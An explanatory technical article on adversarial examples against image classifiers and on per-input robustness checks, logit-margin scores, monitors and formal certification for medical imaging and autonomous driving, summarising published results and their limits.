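# Checking each input for adversarial vulnerability in medical and autonomous-driving AI

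## What an adversarial example is and what a check on one input would measure

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, such as a photograph, scan or sound recording, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model changes its answer even though the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, the alteration is too faint for a person to see. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that neural networks have this weakness, and nobody has removed it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that after a decade of work, networks are still far less resistant to such alterations than human vision is.

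A mistake by a neural network that reads chest X-rays or detects pedestrians in camera frames can injure someone. Some researchers therefore propose a per-input check, which runs alongside the deployed model and estimates how small a change to each incoming scan or frame would alter the decision. Others would let a system act only on decisions proven to be stable under small changes. Still others would focus on testing before deployment, or think tiny alterations are the wrong danger to worry about. These researchers disagree partly about what a per-input check measures and what it means for an input to pass.

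### Budgets, norms and margins

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in a colour image), which run here from 0 to 1. It computes a score for each possible class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the decision and $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each number. Under the usual definition, which Salvatore and colleagues restate, an attack succeeds if the model puts $x+\delta$ in a wrong class while the size of $\delta$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. This budget is the researcher's assumption about the attacker, and a real attacker could exceed it.

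Researchers commonly measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers long. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit there is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The usual $\ell_2$ limit is 0.5, which lets the attacker change one number by half its range or all of them by about two steps each. Researchers use these norms because they can compute with them, although neither closely tracks what a radiologist or a driver would notice.

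A decision is locally robust if no change to the input within the budget would flip it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) defines this for an input $x$ as $f(x_0) = f(x)$ for every point $x_0$ with $\|x_0 - x\|_p \le \epsilon$. This condition doesn't involve the correct label, so a wrong decision can also be locally robust.

Local robustness is a yes-or-no property at a chosen budget. The input margin is the distance behind it, the size of the smallest change that would alter the decision. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define it as

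$$d(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}$$

and call an input non-robust when $d(x) \le \epsilon$. For deep networks the exact value is out of computational reach in general. An attack that finds a flip gives an upper bound on the margin, a proof that no flip exists within some radius gives a lower bound, and the cheapest checks rely on a stand-in such as the logit margin, the gap between the model's two highest raw scores.

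### How invisible changes add up

The margin is easy to compute for a linear classifier, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used that case to explain why the margin can be so small. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels of a grey image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "tumour" if the total is above zero. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one image is 2. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, all by the same amount $\eta$. Each pixel then lowers the total by $0.01\eta$, so all 10,000 lower it by $100\eta$. The total reaches zero at $\eta = 2/100 = 0.02$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ margin of this image, or about 5 on a scale of 255 grey levels.

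For any linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the same reasoning gives an $\ell_\infty$ margin of $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With 40,000 pixels instead of 10,000, and the same weights and total, the margin would be 0.005, a little over one grey level.

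Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel in the example moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker needs. So a model can work well with a grainy sensor and still misclassify an image under an attack of equal amplitude. Training on noise does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and these networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

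Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them behave nearly so. The fast gradient sign method, which comes from the same paper, exploits this. The attacker computes how the model's error $J$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

A network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits attacked with a budget of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is large, though people can still read the digits easily. A budget of 0.007 was enough to make a much larger network misclassify one photograph.

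Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the main cause. Some instead blame features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input, and others blame the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In a version of the geometric explanation, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently places in a given class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of the same thing occupy perhaps 20. On this estimate, almost any image lies close to the region of almost any class. The definition of the margin does not depend on which explanation is right.

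The gradient method is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and uses them. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on one model and uses it against another whose internals are unknown. Examples that Goodfellow and colleagues built on one digit-reading network fooled a second, differently trained one 40.9% of the time. A physical attack alters the object itself, for instance with a sticker on a road sign, and the change reaches the model through the camera. Such an attack can alter a few pixels by far more than any of the budgets above.

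### Robust accuracy and the single patient

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. As an optimisation problem it has two layers,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where the inner step looks for the most damaging change within the budget and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple form of it, half clean images and half attacked ones, and brought the error on attacked digits down from 89.4% to 17.9%.

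Developers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no tested attack within the budget can flip. Salvatore and colleagues note that the measured figure is only an upper bound, since someone may devise a better attack. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One model near the top of its CIFAR-10 table scored 75.28% until a stronger attack lowered the figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists that model as the most robust, based on the older figure.

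The best model on RobustBench's table classifies 93.68% of untouched CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. A network trained without any defence scores 94.78% and 0.0%. This comparison understates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust model is much larger and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of clean accuracy of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

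Of the 10,000 photographs in the test set, the best model's figures imply that it gets 632 wrong before any attack, 7,371 right even under attack, and 1,997 right only until an attacker alters them to make the model get them wrong. A hospital whose model had this profile would know that about one correct answer in five was fragile, but not whether the answer for the scan now on the screen was one of them. Ngnawé and colleagues describe robust accuracy as a global property of the model on a particular test set, and vulnerability as a local property of one input. Finding out whether a new input is vulnerable therefore requires examining that input.

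The global figure also may not carry over from one set of images to another. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their robustness varied widely. At a budget of 0.007, a verification program could prove the decision locally robust on an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. When Le and Cao split the test images into two halves, the networks that were more robust on one half were also more robust on the other. With photographs of frost on Mars, however, the correlation between the halves fell as low as 31.1%. The experiment was small, and Le and Cao call it preliminary, but it gives a buyer reason to distrust a single robustness figure from somebody else's data.

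A check on single inputs is useful only if some of the network's correct decisions are robust. If an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero at a given perturbation budget, all its correct decisions are fragile, so a check at that budget would flag every one and give the doctor no useful information. For this reason, Ngnawé and colleagues restrict their proposal to robustly trained models. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours, has the same restriction.

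### What a check on the received input guarantees

In deployment, the check can only examine the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. It may therefore measure the margin of the altered image instead of the original, but this does not invalidate the check as long as the attacker stays within the budget.

Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the received one, with $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, and suppose the attack succeeded, so $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Because distance is symmetric, $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, and the model classifies it differently. By the definition of the margin, $d(x') \le \epsilon$, so an exact check at radius $\epsilon$ flags $x'$. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) relies on this argument for its guarantee of detecting every adversarial example within the budget, including previously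 unseen kinds, though it also flags some inputs that are not adversarial.

If $d(x') > \epsilon$, the input passes the check, and every point within $\epsilon$ of $x'$ gets the same label. If an attacker altered the input within the budget, the untouched input is one of those points, so the attack did not change the answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds this property into the model, which gives no answer in a strip at least $\epsilon$ wide between any two classes, so no change smaller than $\epsilon$ can move an input from one accepted answer to another.

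An input that passes may still have been manipulated, either without effect or by more than $\epsilon$. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) therefore goes too far when it describes a runtime certificate, meaning a proof attached to a single prediction, as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input. The shared label may also be wrong, because the model may have misclassified the untouched image, as the best CIFAR-10 model does 632 times in 10,000.

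The check still hinders an attacker who ignores the budget. To get a false answer past it, the attacker must push the image across the decision boundary and then further, until it is more than $\epsilon$ from any image that gets a different decision. On a straight line from $x$ to $x'$ these two distances add up, so the total change must exceed $d(x) + \epsilon$, whereas a change of about $d(x)$ would be enough without the check. In the linear example with a check at radius 0.03, the attacker must push the total from 2 to below −3, which takes a shift of more than 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 grey levels instead of 5.

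In the same example, the check flags the untouched image even if no attacker exists, because the image's margin of 0.02 is below 0.03. On the best CIFAR-10 model, a check at 8/255 would flag at least the 1,997 correct but fragile photographs, a fifth of the test set. Better training can reduce that number, but it cannot make a classifier robust at every possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier of real-valued inputs that gives more than one answer has points where it is not locally robust, however small the budget. These points lie along the boundary between answers, and a real scan may fall there.

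All of this assumes an exact check, which no one has for a large network. A check that runs an attack and looks for a changed prediction will miss some fragile inputs, so passing it doesn't guarantee that an input is robust. A check that relies on conservative proofs will flag some robust inputs. Its guarantee also depends on the software, since Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certification programs.

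### Three other kinds of detection

A per-input check is easy to confuse with other alarms that engineers already attach to classifiers. The most similar is adversarial detection, which tries to establish whether someone has tampered with an input, whereas a per-input check establishes whether tampering could change the decision. The two overlap because, by the argument above, a successful attack within the budget always produces a non-robust input. But many untampered inputs are also non-robust, and if attacks are rare, nearly every flag will come from one of these inputs, which makes a flag poor evidence of an attack.

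Ngnawé and colleagues observed that the attacked images in their experiments had logit margins well below the threshold for a flag. But their attack searches for the nearest point across the boundary, so the images sat close to it by construction. An attacker who pushed an image further past the boundary would leave a larger margin, which the check might not flag.

Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs unlike the training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of a house number to one of its ten classes, because those are its only possible outputs, and the definition of the margin allows that decision to be stable. The same is true of a chest model given an X-ray of a knee, so a per-input check could pass both images.

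Misclassification detection estimates whether the answer is wrong, often so that the system can decline to answer. The input margin cannot show whether an answer is wrong, as Ngnawé and colleagues say, because a fragile input may lie on either side of the boundary. The model classifies all 1,997 fragile photographs in the example above correctly. And if a model has learned to overlook a certain kind of tumour, the scans that show it may lie far from the boundary, where the check will pass them.

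## The case for a cheap robustness score on every decision

The argument for checking each input is that adversarial training still leaves many decisions fragile. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found that, depending on the model, 24 to 45 of every 100 test images were classified correctly but could be misclassified after an attack within the usual budget of 8/255. To find such decisions in use, an operator must check each new scan or frame, and Ngnawé and colleagues consider an attack or a formal proof too slow to run on every one in real time. They therefore want a score that the model already produces while making its decision. The logit margin meets this requirement because it takes one subtraction at the end of the forward pass.

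Ngnawé and colleagues expect the score to help an operator reduce risk, direct resources and monitor operations. A hospital could hold back a fragile reading until a radiologist has seen the scan. It could also use the score to choose which scans should get a slower check, either a thorough attack or a formal proof. If the share of fragile decisions rose from month to month, engineers would know that something had changed in the scanner, the patients or the model. The score estimates what an attack would find, and the researchers do not claim that it proves anything about an input.

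The argument depends on a small margin being worth acting on even when nobody has tampered with the input. Without an attack, a fragile answer doesn't change, and it may well be correct. The score's value therefore depends on how likely attacks are, which its proponents do not try to establish. This omission matters less because the score takes almost no compute, so it doesn't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile, provided that false flags also cause little disruption.

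### When the logit margin can replace the input margin

The input margin is a distance between images and the logit margin is a difference between two scores, so there is no guarantee that one tracks the other. The connection runs through the network's last layer. A deep classifier first turns the image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $z$, its features, and then computes a score $s_k(x) = w_k^\top z + b_k$ for each class $k$. This last step is an ordinary linear classifier. The distance from $z$ to the boundary between the winning class $i$ and a rival $j$ is therefore easy to write down:

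$$\frac{s_i(x) - s_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}$$

For $\ell_\infty$ distances, the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. If this sum is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is roughly proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found little difference between using the logit margin and using the exact distance. On their best CIFAR-10 model, the exact distance lowered the share of robust inputs wrongly flagged from 13.3% to 11.5%, and on CIFAR-100 models it changed almost nothing.

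All this concerns distance between features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. The logit margin is useful only if images that lie closer to the boundary in pixels also lie closer to it in features. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if this holds for every pair of inputs. With $d(x)$ for the input margin and $g(x)$ for the logit margin, the condition is

$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff g(x_1) \le g(x_2).$$

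They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for a perfect check. If a model is margin-consistent, then for every budget $\epsilon$ there is a threshold $\lambda$ such that the inputs with $g(x) \le \lambda$ are exactly the non-robust ones. Conversely, if such a threshold exists for every budget, the model is margin-consistent.

Suppose three X-rays A, B and C have input margins of 3/255, 7/255 and 12/255, and logit margins of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.0. At a budget of 8/255, A and B are non-robust and C is robust. If we flag every X-ray whose logit margin is at or below a threshold, any threshold from 1.1 up to, but not including, 2.0 flags A and B and passes C. But if B's logit margin were 2.4 and everything else stayed the same, no threshold would classify all three correctly, because any threshold high enough to flag B would also flag C.

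The proof follows the same pattern. For a margin-consistent model, the threshold is the logit margin of the non-robust input with the largest input margin, here B. Every other non-robust input has an input margin no larger than B's, so its logit margin is no larger either, and the check flags it. Every robust input has a larger input margin than B, so it has a larger logit margin and passes. For the converse, suppose a model's logit margins rank two inputs in the opposite order from their input margins, as with B and C after the change. If the budget is the smaller of the two input margins, 7/255, the check must flag B and pass C, but any threshold high enough to flag B also flags C.

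The theorem covers every budget, but a hospital would normally choose one. At a budget of 5/255, the check still works in the altered example because a threshold of 1 flags A and passes B and C, even though B and C are in the wrong order. Only inputs on opposite sides of the chosen budget have to be in the right order, so a model can fail to meet the definition and still support a good check.

It is less clear why a trained network should come close to meeting the condition. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a scale factor, at least in the directions that lead across the boundary. In support, they report that the distance between the features of an image and those of its nearest attacked version correlates with both margins. A limit on how fast the scores can change would not be enough. If the logit margin can never exceed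 $L$ times the input margin, a large logit margin guarantees a large input margin. But an input with a small logit margin can also have a large input margin, so the logit margin can still rank two inputs in the wrong order.

### How well it works on photographs

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, and they trained a few small ones themselves. For each of the 10,000 test photographs, they estimated the input margin with the FAB attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, with no limit on its size. They then compared the rankings by input margin and logit margin using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the three X-rays above, $\tau$ is 1 before the change and 1/3 after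 it.

Across the 32 models, $\tau$ ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, so the two margins agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs for the worst model and over 92% for the best. Thirty of the models scored at least 0.68. The table shows how well the logit margin detected non-robust inputs at 8/255. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-robust input has a lower logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing scores 50%. FPR@95 is the share of robust inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the non-robust ones.

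| Model | Kendall τ | AUROC | FPR@95 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best check on CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 61.5% | 28.9% |
| Best check on CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 80.2% | 51.1% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model tested | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 41.4% |

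On the two models at the bottom of the table, the check is useless at this setting, because catching 95% of the fragile inputs means flagging five out of six robust ones. On the other thirty, this false positive rate (FPR@95) stayed below 33%. A buyer would have had no warning of the failures. One of the two models, from Xu and colleagues, had the highest clean accuracy of all 32 and was the third most robust on CIFAR-10. Ngnawé and colleagues found that margin consistency does not depend on robust accuracy, so a buyer cannot rely on a model's leaderboard position instead of testing for it. Both failures came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly, though with only two cases this may be a coincidence.

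For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with a learned score, which they call a pseudo-margin. They estimated the input margins of 5,000 training images by attacking them, held back 1,000 of these for validation, and trained a small five-layer network to predict the margin from the model's features, leaving the classifier unchanged. On one model, Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.43 to 0.62 and FPR@95 fell from 83.4% to 33.0%. On the other, $\tau$ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and FPR@95 fell from 82.6% to 51.1%. The features therefore contain information about the input margin that the logit margin lacks. But the better of the two new checks was no better than the weakest of the thirty that worked from the start, and the other still flagged about half of the robust inputs.

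The results also hold for larger images and another norm. For five ImageNet models tested on 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255, FPR@95 was between 25% and 36%. For ten CIFAR-10 models trained for the $\ell_2$ norm, it was between 6% and 22%.

One weakness of the experiment is that it uses an attack, FAB, to determine which inputs are robust. FAB can only overestimate an input margin, so if it misses a small change that flips the decision, a fragile photograph counts as robust and the check counts as correct for passing it. Ngnawé and colleagues compared their margins with the results of AutoAttack, and the two estimates of robust accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. These gaps are small compared with the differences between models, but both attacks may miss the same small changes.

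The choice of data is a greater limitation for medicine and driving. Every image was an everyday photograph from a standard collection, not a medical scan or road scene. The test photographs also came from the same source as the training photographs, so a hospital that bought a scanner from a different manufacturer would be outside the conditions tested. Ngnawé and colleagues leave other sources to future work, along with inputs that an attacker has crafted to mislead the check.

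### What an operator would have to supply

The score takes almost no computation at the moment of decision, but a hospital or carmaker would have to do a good deal of work before using it. It would need the following:

1. A set of perturbations tied to a harm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget suits an attacker who can edit an image file. It doesn't fit a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot.
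2. A radius. If it is too large, the check flags nearly everything, and if it is too small, nearly nothing. On the CIFAR photographs, budgets below 2/255 or above 16/255 split the inputs too unevenly for a useful comparison.
3. A model robust enough for margins to differ usefully. On an undefended network almost every input is fragile at these budgets.
4. A score that ranks inputs correctly on that particular model, and for each class separately. On a weakly margin-consistent model, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation between the two margins varied widely from class to class. In a medical model, the check might then work for one disease and fail for another.
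5. A threshold, fitted on attacked samples of the data that the system will meet in use.
6. A rule for flagged inputs, such as a second reading by a doctor or a handover to the driver.
7. A schedule for refitting the threshold after the model changes or the data drift.

The threshold needs refitting because raw scores have no common scale. Several of Ngnawé and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models share the same small architecture, ResNet-18, but were trained in different ways. The logit margin threshold that caught 95% of non-robust inputs was 1.20 on one of them and 11.04 on another. If a developer retrained the first model by the second one's method and kept the old threshold, the check would miss most of the fragile inputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *FragileFlow* with language models and image-text models. They wanted to find predictions that are correct but close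 to failing, so that training could strengthen them. Because logit margins varied across models and tasks, they set a new threshold for each one, at a chosen percentile of the margins on held-out perturbed data.

A hospital could fit the threshold by attacking its own unlabelled scans, because whether a decision is locally robust doesn't depend on the correct diagnosis. It might not need many scans. For the strongly margin-consistent models, Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random 500 of the 10,000 test photographs, fitted a threshold on them, and used it to estimate robust accuracy on the whole set. The estimates came close to RobustBench's figures, and in most cases 300 photographs were enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. This is encouraging, but robust accuracy is an average over many inputs, so missed and false flags can cancel out. A threshold meant to protect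 individual patients would need a stricter test.

### Averages, earlier inputs and mild changes

The input margin describes the worst change an attacker could find. For some purposes an average is more informative. Average-case robustness is the probability that a random change within the budget leaves the decision alone:

$$r(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = f(x)\right]$$

Two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can differ on this measure, since one may have only a small region of another class nearby while the other has a large one. Ngnawé and colleagues concede that their score can't distinguish between these cases.

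Sampling is the obvious way to estimate $r(x)$, but it needs many samples when flips are rare. If $n$ random changes produce no flip, an operator can say with 95% confidence only that the true flip rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 forward passes for a single image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju addressed how to estimate local robustness efficiently in a 2023 workshop paper on machine learning in healthcare. A year later, Ngnawé and colleagues still called the average version an open problem.

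Even a perfect estimate of the average-case score would not show whether an attacker could change the decision. At a budget of 0.02, the image in the earlier linear tumour example has an average-case score of effectively 1, although an attacker with the same budget can flip the decision. An operator worried about sensor noise could reasonably use the average, but it would mislead one worried about attackers.

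A different kind of check compares each new input with those the system has already seen. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, KDD 2025) presents such a monitor. It stores every input with the model's answer. When a new input arrives, it searches the record for inputs within distance $\epsilon$ that received a different answer. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a human expert. The monitor needs no access to the model's internals and no assumption about margin consistency. An alarm is also conclusive, because the small change from the new input to the stored one flips the decision.

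The absence of an alarm, on the other hand, means little, because the monitor can only find a violation if two nearly identical inputs have both arrived. Gupta and colleagues ensured this by including attacked photographs in the stream. They report violation rates of 0.948 for an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 0.196 for a robust one. The column is labelled as percentages, but these are almost certainly fractions, since RobustBench's figures imply that an undefended model classifies 94.8% of photographs correctly but not robustly, compared with 20.0% for its best model. The monitor therefore found about as many violations as we would expect when it can compare each attacked photograph with the original. If an attacker alters a scan before it reaches a hospital's model, the hospital would usually have no original on record.

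Gupta and colleagues also tried a looser notion of similarity, using a second network to judge whether two images show the same thing. In most cases, the violation rate fell as they corrupted the images more severely. They suspect that badly corrupted images no longer counted as similar to their originals, so a changed answer wasn't recorded as a violation. An operator relying on this version might get fewer alarms as image quality worsened.

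A check can also alter each input slightly and test whether the model's answer changes. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh asked in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* whether this gives an operator information beyond the model's ordinary output. They altered each image in six ways: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the answer stays the same with how much the model's confidence moves. The six alterations aren't chosen to make the model fail, so the score is closer to a measure of average-case robustness than of the input margin. Kalita and Singh also aimed to predict which answers were wrong, rather than to measure adversarial vulnerability.

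For that purpose, consistency added nothing on clean images. On 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.876 for the model's highest class probability. An inequality explains much of this. If an alteration shifts the list of class scores by $\Delta$, it can flip the answer only if

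$$g(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

because the leading score must fall and a rival's must rise by at least $g(x)$ between them. Whether an image flips therefore depends on its logit margin and on how far the alteration moves its scores. Kalita and Singh found that, among images with similar logit margins, the size of the movement hardly differed between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.515). The ordinary output already contained the useful part.

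This is some support for the logit margin as the score that takes less compute, but it doesn't confirm Ngnawé and colleagues' claim for it, because Kalita and Singh used ordinary networks rather than adversarially trained ones and never measured input margins. They did derive a guarantee from the inequality. They measured how far the six alterations moved the scores of 1,000 unlabelled images, and used the results to set a logit margin above which a flip is rare. They allowed up to 5% of certified images to flip, and no more than 0.3% did in any of 84 runs. The guarantee covers only those six alterations, and only new images that resemble the calibration images. It applied to 23% of images on average, and to barely 1% of CIFAR-10 images on convolutional networks.

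Consistency did help where something had corrupted the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy noise, checking whether the answer stayed the same after a slight blur predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the logit margin. When Kalita and Singh attacked photographs with a budget of 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The highest class probability scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack gave the wrong answer a very high probability. The advantage disappeared when the attack was also designed for stability. At 4/255 the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09, although only 6% of those attacks still changed the model's answer, down from 98%.

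The study's one medical dataset contains small retinal scans in four categories. Networks that used general-purpose image features classified only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly, yet more than 91% of the alterations left their answers unchanged. One network recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina. These scans made up 8% of the training set and a quarter of the test set. The network's wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers, so a clinic that trusted the model because its answers were stable would have missed most of the drusen.

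## The case for accepting only certified decisions

Even on the models where the logit margin works best, a threshold that catches 95% of fragile inputs misses the other 5%, and the hospital cannot tell which scans those are. Researchers who work on certification think this makes the margin unsuitable for any decision that could injure someone, because a correlation over 10,000 photographs describes the group and may not hold for a particular input. They want a certificate for each decision, meaning a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that no change to the input within a stated radius would alter the answer. A system built this way acts only on certified decisions and hands every other input to a person or a fallback.

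Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, make a similar complaint about defences tested only against attacks, since a model that withstands every known attack may fail against a new one. They name autonomous driving and medical imaging as fields where such a failure could have severe consequences. A certificate covers every change within the radius, including those no attack has found.

Researchers obtain certificates by analysing a trained network, taking a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input, or building a network whose scores can change only slightly when the input changes slightly.

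### Proving one decision at a time

A verification program takes a network, an input image and a budget that limits how much the image may change. It analyzes all the images within that budget at once to determine whether the network would classify any of them differently from the original. It may find such an image (a counterexample), prove that none exists, or run out of time.

Most of these programs handle networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose only one pixel of a scan can change, and $t$ runs from −1 to 1 as the pixel goes from its darkest to its lightest permitted value. Two units compute $a = \max(0, t)$ and $b = \max(0, -t)$, and the score for "tumour" leads the score for "no tumour" by $1.5 - a - b$. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least $1.5 - 1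 - 1 = -0.5$. A negative lead would flip the answer, so this bound is too loose to certify the decision.

The bound is too pessimistic because $a$ and $b$ can't both be 1. Linear bound propagation avoids this problem by bounding each unit's response from above with a linear function of the pixel. Here $a \le (1+t)/2$ and $b \le (1-t)/2$. These bounds sum to 1 for every $t$, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the decision is locally robust.

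In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true responses build up from layer to layer, and the final bound may again be too loose. The program then splits the problem into cases. If $t \ge 0$, then $b = 0$ and $a = t$, and if $t \le 0$, then $a = 0$ and $b = -t$. Within each case the unit is linear, so there is no gap. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually settles the question, but each split doubles the number of cases. With 50 undecided units there could be $2^{50}$ cases, about a million billion, although good programs can usually rule out most of them in groups.

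Nobody expects to find a verification method that is always fast. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of test problems that help to show why. Each problem turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, and solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ conditions becomes a network with $v$ inputs, one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ units and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 for some input of 0s and 1s only if the formula has a solution, and the second rises above zero if any input isn't exactly 0 or 1. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, which most computer scientists believe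 is impossible.

Real networks may be easier to verify than the worst case. In the 2025 competition, seven programs completed 25 sets of problems. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on six of those sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
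| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but its problems allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and problems with few changeable pixels are much easier. The vision transformers are tiny, and the budget was only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the images undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sets and removed images that a simple method could verify, so a hospital running the program on every input would see a higher success rate than these figures.

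The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for driving. The 45 problems cover three networks, with three images per network and five budgets per image. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for 43 of them and proved robustness for none. A car that accepted only certified readings from these networks would have rejected all nine signs, even at the smallest budget. The networks use simplified weights to save energy, and their designers report no training for robustness, so the result is better evidence about ordinary networks than about what verification could do with a more robust one.

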